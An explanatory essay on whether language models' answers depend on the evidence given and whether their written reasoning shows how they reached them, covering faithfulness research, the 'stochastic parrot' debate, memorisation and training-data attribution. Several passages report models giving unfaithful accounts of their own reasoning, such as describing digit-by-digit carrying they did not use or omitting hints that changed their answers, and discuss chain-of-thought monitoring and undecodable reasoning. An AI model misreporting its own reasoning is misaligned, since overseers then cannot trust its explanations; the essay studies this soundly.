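# Whether a language model's answers track evidence, and whether its stated reasoning shows how it reached them

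## What drives an answer and whether the stated reasons report it

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People often say that such a model only repeats what humans have written. A related academic analogy, the "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls the analogy increasingly contested. The idea that models only repeat human writing also fits how many people think chatbots work. In a survey of Americans that *How do people think AI works?* (2026) discusses, 45% of respondents thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% picked the accurate description, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned.

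The remark conflates two questions. The first is whether a model's answer depends on the evidence it is given. If someone pastes in a report of a drug trial and asks about the drug, the answer may come from the report or from what people usually write about the drug. The second is whether the reasons a model gives for its answer are what produced it. A model can follow the evidence and misdescribe how it did so, or ignore the evidence and say openly that it is relying on common opinion.

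### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the transformer, the network design behind essentially all current large language models, processes them. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers encoding the token's identity and its position in the text. The vectors then pass through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier positions into each position's vector, and a further computation transforms each vector separately. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations. The network uses the last vector in the final layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs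 the network again on the longer text.

Write $w_0$ for the prompt and $F(w)$ for the token that comes out when the text $w$ goes in. Each step is then

$$w_{k+1} = w_k \cdot F(w_k),$$

where the dot means joining the token onto the end. The new token is the only new thing that the next run has to work with.

What $F$ does depends on the network's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training and fixed while people use the model. In pretraining, developers run the network over huge amounts of text and adjust the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This task doesn't dictate how the network makes its predictions. It can predict the end of a famous quotation by memorising it, but the best way to predict what follows "412 + 389 =" across many such sums is to have some method of adding. Every answer a model gives is produced by predicting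 the next token, so that description doesn't settle whether the model recalled a particular answer or worked it out.

Developers then train the network further. In one method, people compare responses, and training adjusts the weights to make the kind they prefer more likely. In another, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to high-reward attempts.

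### The chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text a model writes as working before it gives its answer. A reasoning model is one trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical response notes that the third side is missing, applies Pythagoras to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the root to get 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Because the software feeds every token back in, the "13" is in the input when the model reaches the addition.

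Nothing in the training guarantees that such working records how the model got to 30. Pretraining makes a model more likely to produce text that resembles what people write, and people who explain an addition usually describe carrying the one. The model is therefore likely to give that explanation however it reached the sum. Barez and colleagues recount a case that Lindsey and colleagues traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. For 36 + 59, the network combined ordinary calculation with a kind of lookup, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying.

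The model gave that account after answering, so the case is more direct evidence about explanations given afterward than about reasoning written before an answer. But Barez and colleagues give a general reason to expect a gap between the stated reasoning and the model's computation in both. A transformer computes along many routes at once, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences, so it can follow at most one of those routes even when several contributed to the answer.

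Rewarding a model during training doesn't ensure that its stated reasoning reports what drove its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning is under no pressure except to help reach a correct one. Reasoning that does so earns the same reward whether or not it mentions what mattered. One benefit is that nothing directly pushes the reasoning to look respectable either, so it may contain things that training discourages in the final output, such as an intent to misbehave. Human ratings create a different pressure, since raters can only favour explanations they find convincing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the underlying mistake in an argument it credits to Šekrst. People read text that training has produced alongside a process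 as a report on that process, though nothing in the training justifies reading it that way.

### Why the written steps can still do real work

Written working can help a model reach its answer. For example, a model might have to track a ball under one of five cups in a row through a long list of swaps. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the previous one. A transformer that must answer at once has a fixed number of layers in which to follow the whole list, so it will fail if the list is long enough. If it writes down the arrangement after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

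Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a version of this for transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. Without a chain of thought, such a network can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at a depth that stays fixed however long the input grows. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects lies outside that class. With $T$ written steps, and vectors whose length grows with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ gates can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that a number of steps logarithmic in the input's length adds little power, while a number proportional to it adds much more on sequential problems.

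Li and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks of this sort, including composed rearrangements and repeated squaring. Networks that wrote out their steps needed only a few layers, while those that didn't needed many more or failed.

Within a transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers and can return to the first layer only through a written token. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point, where a person can read it.

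It is less clear how reassuring this is. The theorem concerns what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, and a trained network need not use its written working that way. Korbak and colleagues allow that a model could use tokens with meanings that people can't decode, though they think pretraining on human language makes ordinary usage the default. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens let models solve problems they had previously failed. And if the network can answer a question in one run, it needs no written working, so any text it produces need not show how it reached the answer. I would not apply the theory to the triangle problem, because a large model may well solve it without writing a step.

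### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness and plausibility in the way much later work uses the terms. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real basis for the prediction. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

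Reading an explanation carefully doesn't show whether it is faithful to the model's process. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge this would already understand the process and wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the highlights, because the nicer-looking ones go with the right answers, but they would have nothing to do with how the system decided.

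Whether an answer is correct is a separate question from whether the stated reasoning shows how the model reached it. Suppose the model in the triangle problem miscalculates the third side as 14 and answers 31. The answer is wrong, but the working may accurately show how the model got there. If the model instead writes 16 for the third side, uses 13 in the addition without comment, and answers 30, the answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the written steps. The 13 must have come from something the model left out. Young (2026) relies on the same distinction in *Lie to Me*. About 6.7% of the official answers in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for models, are wrong. Those errors distort accuracy scores, but they don't affect a test of whether a model mentions a hint that changed its answer. Young's twelve models scored between 39.7% and 89.9% on that test.

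Researchers disagree about how much an explanation has to include. Barez and colleagues require that the steps matter to the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on the steps, that the account include every critical cause, and that the reasoning be sound. They are right to hedge on soundness, because a model that reasons badly and writes down that reasoning has reported it accurately. The contested condition is the third, completeness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that summarizing a distributed computation in a few sentences always loses something, so a missing factor may show only that the account is incomplete. That seems right, but an omission matters more when the missing factor decided the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg advised measuring degrees of faithfulness, for particular models, tasks and even single inputs, instead of asking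 for a yes or no.

The distinction matters in practice because researchers often ignore it. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and estimated that 21.7% base methods or safety arguments on the assumption that the text shows how the model computed its answer. For medical papers, the estimate was 14 of 35.

### A table of trial results and two drugs

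Suppose a user gives a model the results of a trial and asks which of two drugs is safer. In the trial, 30 of 1,000 patients on drug A had serious side effects, compared with 60 of 1,000 on drug B. Most existing writing about these drugs also describes A as safer. The model answers "A".

The model may have followed the table and cited it, or followed the table but given A's good reputation as its reason. It may instead have repeated the common view and said it was recalling that view, or repeated the common view while citing the table. The last case is a rationalisation, meaning stated reasoning that supports an answer settled on other grounds.

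These four cases can produce only two texts. The model may write "A, because the trial recorded fewer serious side effects" whether the table decided the answer or played no part. It may write "A, which doctors generally regard as safer" whether the answer came from recall or from figures it doesn't mention. A reader therefore can't tell from the text alone what decided the answer.

To test whether the figures affect the model's answer, researchers can give it a second prompt that is identical except that the figures are swapped, so that A now has 60 patients with serious side effects and B has 30. They call this altered copy a counterfactual input.

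| What the model does | Answer before the exchange | Answer after it | Reason given after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the table and says so | A | B | The trial figures |
| Follows the table, gives another reason | A | B | Reputation, or anything except the figures |
| Repeats the common view, cites the table | A | A | The trial figures, which now favour B |
| Repeats the common view and says so | A | A | The common view |

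An experimenter can test whether a model's answer depends on the figures in a question by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes. The answer tracks the evidence if it changes when the relevant evidence does, and in the direction the evidence warrants. The model is reciting if it gives an answer because that answer is common in its training text, regardless of the case at hand. Once the experimenter knows which of these is happening, they can check the model's stated reason against it.

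The experimenter must exchange only the figures, because swapping whole rows would make a model that always names the drug in the top row look as if it reads the figures. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) uses pairs of claims designed to avoid this kind of problem, such as that vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo and that it significantly decreases it. The wording is otherwise identical, so only the trial's finding can separate the true claim from the false one. Since models often choose tokens partly at random, the experimenter also needs to run each prompt many times.

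When the model follows the table but gives another reason, even a clean exchange doesn't show whether that reason also influenced the answer. The figures might lead the model to write that A is gentler on the liver, and that sentence might then lead it to answer "A". Zaman and Srivastava found effects of this kind with planted hints, where a hint that the chain of thought never mentioned could still affect the answer partly through what the chain did contain. To test for such an effect, an experimenter has to edit the written reasoning or examine the model's activations, for instance with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from activations.

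Real experiments resemble the drug table fairly closely. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions comparing medical treatments, each with reports of the relevant trials, and replaced the treatment's name throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, a household object or a poison. They asked nine models the questions with and without the trial reports. Without the reports, the models were more likely to answer that the effect was uncertain. With them, the models mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported, even when the treatment was now mustard gas. This is hard to explain as repetition of common opinion, because people don't commonly write that mustard gas is good medicine. Unlike the drug example, though, the experiment didn't reverse the findings, so a model that recognised a published trial despite the changed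 name could have recalled its conclusion. Users also shouldn't always want a model to follow the evidence it is given, for instance when the treatment is a poison.

The four cases are also purer than what models do in practice. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked models to estimate the risk that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within a day. In their main model, the small open Qwen3-8B, strongly worsening respiratory measurements raised the estimate by 45 percentage points on average, and strongly improving ones lowered it by 26. Repeating information already in the record barely changed it. When they kept the patient's measurements fixed and changed only an earlier risk estimate in the prompt, from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26 points. This effect isn't recitation, because the earlier estimate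 came from the prompt and not from the training text, but it shows that an answer can track the evidence and still depend heavily on something else.

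## The argument that language models only repeat text

The argument that language models only repeat text comes mainly from two papers co-written by the linguist Emily Bender, though the claims in both are more careful than that. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) built on that conclusion in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and coined the phrase "stochastic parrot", which people now use for the whole argument. "Stochastic" means random in a way that follows probabilities.

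### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller separate form from meaning. Form is the part of language that anyone can observe, such as marks on a page. Meaning connects form to something outside language. When someone says "Open the window!", they want the listener to grasp a purpose, which Bender and Koller call the communicative intent. Writing $E$ for the set of expressions and $I$ for the set of intents, they define meaning as a relation

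$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

which contains each pair $(e, i)$ where people can use the expression $e$ to evoke the intent $i$. Understanding is the process of getting from $e$ to $i$. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something that isn't language.
2. A language model, as Bender and Koller use the term, learns only by predicting strings of text, so its training data contain expressions and nothing else.
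3. Expressions alone don't carry enough information to recover the relation.
4. Therefore a language model can't learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

The octopus thought experiment is meant to support the third premise, which needs the most defence. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things A and B write about, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

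The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that after messages with similar wording. A accepts the reply, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't give useful advice because it can't connect "bear" or "stick" to anything in the world.

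The bear scene is a prediction about behaviour, which Bender and Koller tested on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. One of GPT-2's suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six and ten. They argued that this addition problem was beyond any pure language model.

That forecast was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 and also trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers when its prompt included a few worked examples. Bender and Koller had reasoned that because people always find new things to say, an octopus with no grasp of meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a system can instead learn a procedure, such as addition, that works on cases it has never seen. This doesn't settle whether a procedure for giving good advice about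 bears would amount to understanding.

Taken strictly, the argument also applies only to models that were pretrained on text and trained on nothing else, so it is narrower than its reputation suggests. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They argue that it couldn't learn to run a program, because code alone doesn't show what happens when a machine executes it. But they concede that some of that code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner able to recognise those tests would have part of what was missing. They make similar concessions for photographs paired with text and for exercises labelled with the right answer. Developers of current chatbots use all these kinds of training, including rewards for programs that pass tests.

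### From the octopus to the parrot

Most of the 2021 paper is about the costs and harms of ever larger models, such as their energy use and the biases in training data too large to document. Bender and colleagues make the parrot comparison while explaining why people find generated text meaningful. When people talk, they share common ground, mean something by their words, and picture what the other person is thinking. Readers bring the same habits to any text in a language they know, so they imagine an author behind it even when they know nothing about who wrote it.

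"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model has no communicative intent and no model of the world or of the reader's mind, because its training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". On this view, readers supply the coherence they see in its text. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how those forms combine, without reference to meaning.

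The practical conclusion is that people will trust such text as if someone had vouched for it. Bender and colleagues give the example of a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" on Facebook in Arabic. Automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The translation was wrong but fluent, and readers could not tell from it that the man had meant something else.

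### Five claims under one phrase

People now use "stochastic parrot" to make at least five different claims. Each could be true while the others are false, and experiments could provide evidence against only some of them.

| Claim | What it predicts | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs are copies | Long stretches of output match the training text | Correct output with no source in the training text |
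| Models use only surface statistics | Accuracy collapses when familiar wording points to the wrong answer | Accuracy that survives the change |
| Text alone can't give words meaning | Models trained only on text fail tests that require knowledge of the world | Success on those tests, unless the claim is true by definition |
| Nobody stands behind the words as a speaker does | Nothing about accuracy | A change in who is answerable for the text |
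| Fluency misleads readers | People trust fluent errors more than clumsy ones | Readers who catch both equally often |

Hardly anyone who studies language models defends the first claim in its plain form. One of the 2021 paper's authors has since written that the models aren't designed for verbatim playback, and that they reproduce small spans of text according to how likely each is to come next. Models do repeat some passages word for word, but they have also proved theorems that nobody had proved before. The claim about small spans is easier to defend, but it rules out very little, because almost any English sentence, including one by a careful human author, consists of short phrases that other people have already written.

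The second claim had the best experimental support when the two papers appeared. Both cite Niven and Kao's work on BERT, a 2018 Google language model that had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Niven and Kao added copies of the test items with one part negated, so that no word appeared more often with one answer than with the other. BERT's accuracy then fell to chance. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another largely by how much their wording overlapped. On pairs chosen so that overlap gave the wrong answer, it scored well below chance.

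Those are good experiments, and they show how BERT passed those tests. Bender and colleagues concluded more broadly that no language understanding takes place in any approach of this kind, but results on one model can't establish that. The same method can give the opposite result on a later model. Experimenters can also set problems in an invented language, where there is no familiar answer to repeat. Calling a model "statistical" doesn't settle the question, because everything a network learns comes from regularities in its training data. Some of these regularities concern only wording, such as which words tend to go with the answer "true", while others concern what the wording is about. A model that had learned the second kind would pass a test that BERT failed.

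The third claim can be read as a forecast that a system trained only on text will eventually fail a sensitive enough test, or as a definition under which nothing qualifies as understanding without a link to communicative intents. People switch between these readings, although the addition problem counts against the forecast and no test score is relevant to the definition. Bender and Koller come close to switching from the forecast to the definition when they discuss translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. They write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggest that the lesson might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That may be right, but their argument could be defended against any other success in the same way.

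Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't pick up German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds by listening to a live speaker but not by listening to recordings. Children seem to need joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. This evidence about children doesn't show what a network can extract from trillions of words, far more than any child hears.

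A common reply is that Deafblind people form concepts without sight or hearing, so no particular sense is necessary. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas made this argument in 2021, citing Helen Keller. In slides from a talk, Bender (2026) objects that the argument demeans Deafblind people by likening them to something plainly not human. That objection doesn't address whether concepts require senses. Keller's case can't show that text alone is enough, though, because she could touch things and had a teacher who spelled words into her hand, so it involves the joint attention that Bender and Koller describe.

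No measurement of a model can test the fourth claim. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues distinguish genuine communicative intent from merely steering output toward a topic or style by asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of its output. That accountability is a social arrangement, so it can change when the model doesn't. If a court made an airline honour everything its chatbot promised, someone would become accountable for the chatbot's text without any change to the network's weights. A model could also give perfect medical advice without anyone being accountable for it.

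The fifth claim is about people, so it has to be tested by studying readers. Bender and Koller point to ELIZA, a simple conversation program from 1966 that users became attached to even though they knew what it was. The claim doesn't depend on the other four, because a model that understood every word it produced could still mislead people with fluent prose that was wrong. The claim also covers stated reasoning that is plausible but not faithful.

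### Whether a chatbot is still a next-token predictor

The most common version of the argument today is that a chatbot only predicts the next word and so can't be reasoning. The journalist Kelsey Piper replies in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) that next-word prediction describes only the first stage of training. Later training teaches a model to follow instructions and to give responses that its developers approve of, such as accurate ones.

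To illustrate the difference, Piper asked GPT-2, as it stood after pretraining, who was president in 1880 and told it to answer in iambic pentameter. GPT-2 treated the instruction as part of a text to continue and produced a passage about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor. Given the same request, a model trained to follow instructions wrote a rather bad poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president then. Piper also describes how Claude, running as an agent on her computer, found a screenshot of an error message and repaired the video game modification that had caused it.

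Her examples show that later training changes what a model does with a prompt, but they don't support her claim that almost all its intelligent behaviour comes from that training. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, as Piper acknowledges, so her comparison mixes the effects of training and size. The 2021 paper contains a better comparison. Researchers gave a prompt of questions and answers about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company, to GPT-3 before it had been trained to follow instructions. The model kept to the format and produced a detailed biography of the group's leader.

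A commenter on Piper's article made a stronger objection, that all language models predict the next token at every stage. Fine-tuning, the further training on narrower material, only shifts the predictions, the commenter wrote, and nearly all the information is already in the pretrained model. This is correct about the mechanism, since a chatbot still computes a probability for every token and the software still picks one. The objection also answers another of Piper's points, that models can write deliberately unpredictable text on request, because surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for it.

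However, "predict" is a misleading word for what a model does after reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model's probabilities forecast what a human writer put next. Reinforcement learning then shifts them toward whatever earned a reward, after which they describe only how likely the model is to write each token. Piper is therefore right that the purpose of the training has changed, although the mechanism is still the same, as her commenter says.

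Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, thinks both sides put too much weight on the fact that language models are trained to predict the next token. He argues that people who say models only repeat text confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. Alexander adds that, according to predictive coding, a prominent theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. People don't conclude from this that humans merely predict sensations. Similarly, next-token training shaped a language model's internal workings, but finding out what the model computes requires examining them.

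His example is deciding where a line of text should break, which is a real case of next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude tracks how many characters it has written on the current line. It represents the count as a position along a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the length of the line by what amounts to rotating one curve against another. This method would be hard to guess from the training task, and it is very different from looking up which token usually follows the last one.

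This refutes the inference from "trained to predict" to "only predicts", even if predictive coding is wrong about brains. It doesn't establish whether a model recalls or works out its answer to any other question. Alexander's analogy with the brain also doesn't refute Bender and Koller's premise about meaning, because a brain predicts light, sound and touch, which come from the world, while a model in pretraining predicts text. Alexander recognises this as a separate argument and leaves it for a later piece. The line-break example concerns the layout of text, not anything the text describes.

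### What defenders of the phrase say now

Margaret Mitchell, another author of the 2021 paper, denies in the title of a 2026 post that AI is a stochastic parrot. She applies the phrase to language models but not to AI systems, which may combine a language model with search, tools and other software. She also defends the phrase as a warning against inferring intelligence from a machine's fluent language. She says people do this because they associate fluency with intelligence, and that they rely on concepts such as thought and understanding, which people developed to describe other things.

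The warning is sound, since fluency is poor evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that language models don't understand. Mitchell's distinction also means that the phrase "stochastic parrot" applies to less than most people who use it suppose. When people call ChatGPT a stochastic parrot, they mean the product, which can search the web and run code, but on Mitchell's account the phrase doesn't apply to the product.

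Salvaggio gives a more detailed defence, going through the 2021 definition line by line. He uses the phrase to mean a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability. He agrees with the paper that a model has no communicative intent, because it writes only in response to a prompt and has no message of its own. He also answers the objection that the training data are full of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He argues that the data preserve the form of that sharing, and that a model can learn the form without the intention.

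Salvaggio has more trouble with the rest of the definition. It says the text isn't grounded in any model of the world, but he allows that a language model may have a model of its own closed world, built from how people write. He thinks connecting it to a live railway timetable doesn't change much, because the train's position still reaches it as text. That is a reasonable point about meaning, but for someone who wants to know whether the train has left, it matters more that the answer changes when the timetable does. Salvaggio finds it hardest to accept that the text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, since companies adjust their models to human ratings, and so to an imagined reader.

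Another defence, *In defense of stochastic parrots* (2026), keeps the phrase as a description rather than a criticism. It calls a model stochastic because it picks text by probability, and a parrot because nothing conscious is inside. The essay grants that the output is useful to millions of people, but sees a danger in that usefulness, because students use chatbots to save effort, and effort is how people learn. In a footnote, it accepts that newer training methods have improved models a great deal, but holds that models still take in and put out language. This position is consistent, but it no longer predicts that a model will fail at anything. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, likewise set aside whether language models work. They use the metaphor to ask what people lose when they hand over mental labour, and who is harmed.

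Bender herself has conceded much less. In slides for a talk on ChatGPT and similar systems, Bender (2024) wrote that a language model learns only which sequence of letters and punctuation is likely to come next. Alexander's reply applies here, since predicting the letters after a sum may require learning to add. The most popular retort is that people might be stochastic parrots too, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted a version of it. Elsewhere, Bender (2024) wrote that she won't talk with people who don't take her humanity as a starting point, and in a later talk Bender (2025) discussed the question as an example of dehumanisation. Her refusal makes sense as a response to an insult, but Alexander's comparison between brains and networks still needs an answer because it doesn't require anyone to doubt that she is human.

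Her recent writing focuses more on how people talk about these systems. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "AI" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to saying that a chatbot makes mistakes or is a helpful assistant, because such words hide how different these systems are from human minds. They add that a chatbot "does not actually answer your questions". If only a speaker can answer, this follows from the fourth claim, and no experimental result would count for or against it. Even if a model asked which of two drugs is safer reversed its output whenever someone swapped the trial figures, Bender and Inie could still decline to call that output an answer.

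## Tracing answers back to the training text

The simplest version of the parrot claim is that a model's answer is already somewhere in its training text, which is sometimes true. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes giving the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" to Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has released. When the model always picks the most probable next token, it continues with the text of the first Harry Potter novel. Cooper, Lemley and other researchers extracted a nearly verbatim copy of the whole book from this model. Most of the differences were formatting changes or American spellings in place of British ones.

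Training made each next token of the novel far more probable than any other, so the model reproduces the text token by token, even though its weights don't contain the novel as a file. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call getting the text back out extraction. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). A chatbot that never recites a book may still have memorised it, because the company may filter what users see.

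Lemley and Cooper warn against generalising from such cases, even about a single model, because a model may memorise one book and retain only broad patterns from another. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether an answer is a copy.

### Searching the training text for matches

The direct way to settle it is to search the training text. Outsiders usually can't, because most developers keep that text private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that compares a response with all of it, 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

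1. It finds every stretch of the response that appears word for word in the training data, leaving out any that lies inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive matches. For each one it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens, so long matches and rare words give small products. It keeps the smallest, one for every twenty tokens of the response.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each match.
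4. It merges overlapping matches, and merges excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words fit the prompt and response.

The search takes about four and a half seconds because the tool uses a list of every position in the training data, sorted like a dictionary by the text that starts there. It finds the longest match for a string of words by looking up where the string would belong in the list and checking the entries on either side.

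In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found the same words on web pages. In another, OLMo correctly answered a combinatorics problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the tool found one line of its working in the data from OLMo's later training. That line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The match doesn't show that OLMo copied the solution, since the same line is useful in many problems.

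Liu and colleagues warn that a document matching the output may not have caused it. The number of highlighted passages doesn't measure copying either, since the tool keeps a fixed share of matches however ordinary they are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) overstates what the matches show when it says the process identifies memorised content. Its example is a short biography of Celine Dion, with matches such as "Her career took off when she won the 1988". There are only so many ways to write that sentence, and many pages about her must contain something like it.

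Exact search also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match into fragments that many programs share, so the true source no longer ranked first. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored roughly 30 to 45 points below a method that compares overall similarity.

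The search is even less informative for opinions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to an OLMo model's moral judgments and found little verbatim overlap with the training data. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the reasoning before the judgment and about 1% were in the judgment itself. This difference partly reflects length, since the judgment is much shorter than the reasoning. A model can also repeat the common view that something is wrong without matching any sentence in the training data.

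### How much a model can store

Another test of the claim is whether the training text would fit inside the model. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures storage through compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode that text using the model. If the model gives text $x$ the probability $p(x)$, the encoding takes about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits.

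Some of that saving comes from general knowledge. A model that can do arithmetic can predict the 31 digits of $2^{100}$ without having seen them. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model with a reference model that knows the general patterns, and count only the extra saving:

$$\text{memorised bits} \approx -\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \log_2 \max\{p(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}.$$

To find the most a model can store, the researchers trained models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so any saving must come from storing the sequences themselves. With more data, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

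At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cite a model of that size whose training text took up around 7 terabytes, roughly two thousand times as much. The estimate is a large extrapolation, because their table of capacities stops at models with about 7 million weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on a different set of transformers and found only about 0.8 bits per weight, but doesn't present this as an upper limit. Whichever figure is closer, the 8-billion-weight model can't store all its training text, because its file is about 32 gigabytes and can't hold more information than that.

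So a model can't have stored most of its training text word for word, but it can still have stored any particular part. A novel takes up less than a megabyte, which is why a model can reproduce Harry Potter even though its average storage per training token is tiny. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised it until their capacity was full, then memorised less as they learned more general patterns.

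### Estimating which documents shaped an answer

A document can affect an answer without sharing any words with it. A researcher could measure this effect directly by removing the document from the training data, retraining the model and comparing the answers, but doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining by calculating how the answer would change if one document counted slightly more in training.

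Write $L(x,\theta)$ for how badly a model with weights $\theta$ predicts document $x$. Training looks for weights that make the average of this loss small. If document $x$ gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, training will settle on slightly different weights:

$$\theta^*(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i,\theta) + \varepsilon L(x,\theta)\right].$$

If $f$ is the log-probability that the model gives to an answer, the document's influence on the answer is

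$$\left.\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x,\theta^*).$$

The last term, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which training on the document moves the weights. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly the training data as a whole keeps the weights from moving in each direction. The first term measures how much the resulting movement changes the answer's probability. A positive score means the document makes the answer more likely.

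*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 that needed simple mathematics. The smaller model did sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. For every question, the researchers scored 5 million documents from the pretraining data by their influence on the whole response, including the written working.

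For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55% of the factual questions, but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Ruis and colleagues attribute the larger model's lower factual figure to more obscure questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found the result of a step in documents outside the top 500, so the mathematical answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

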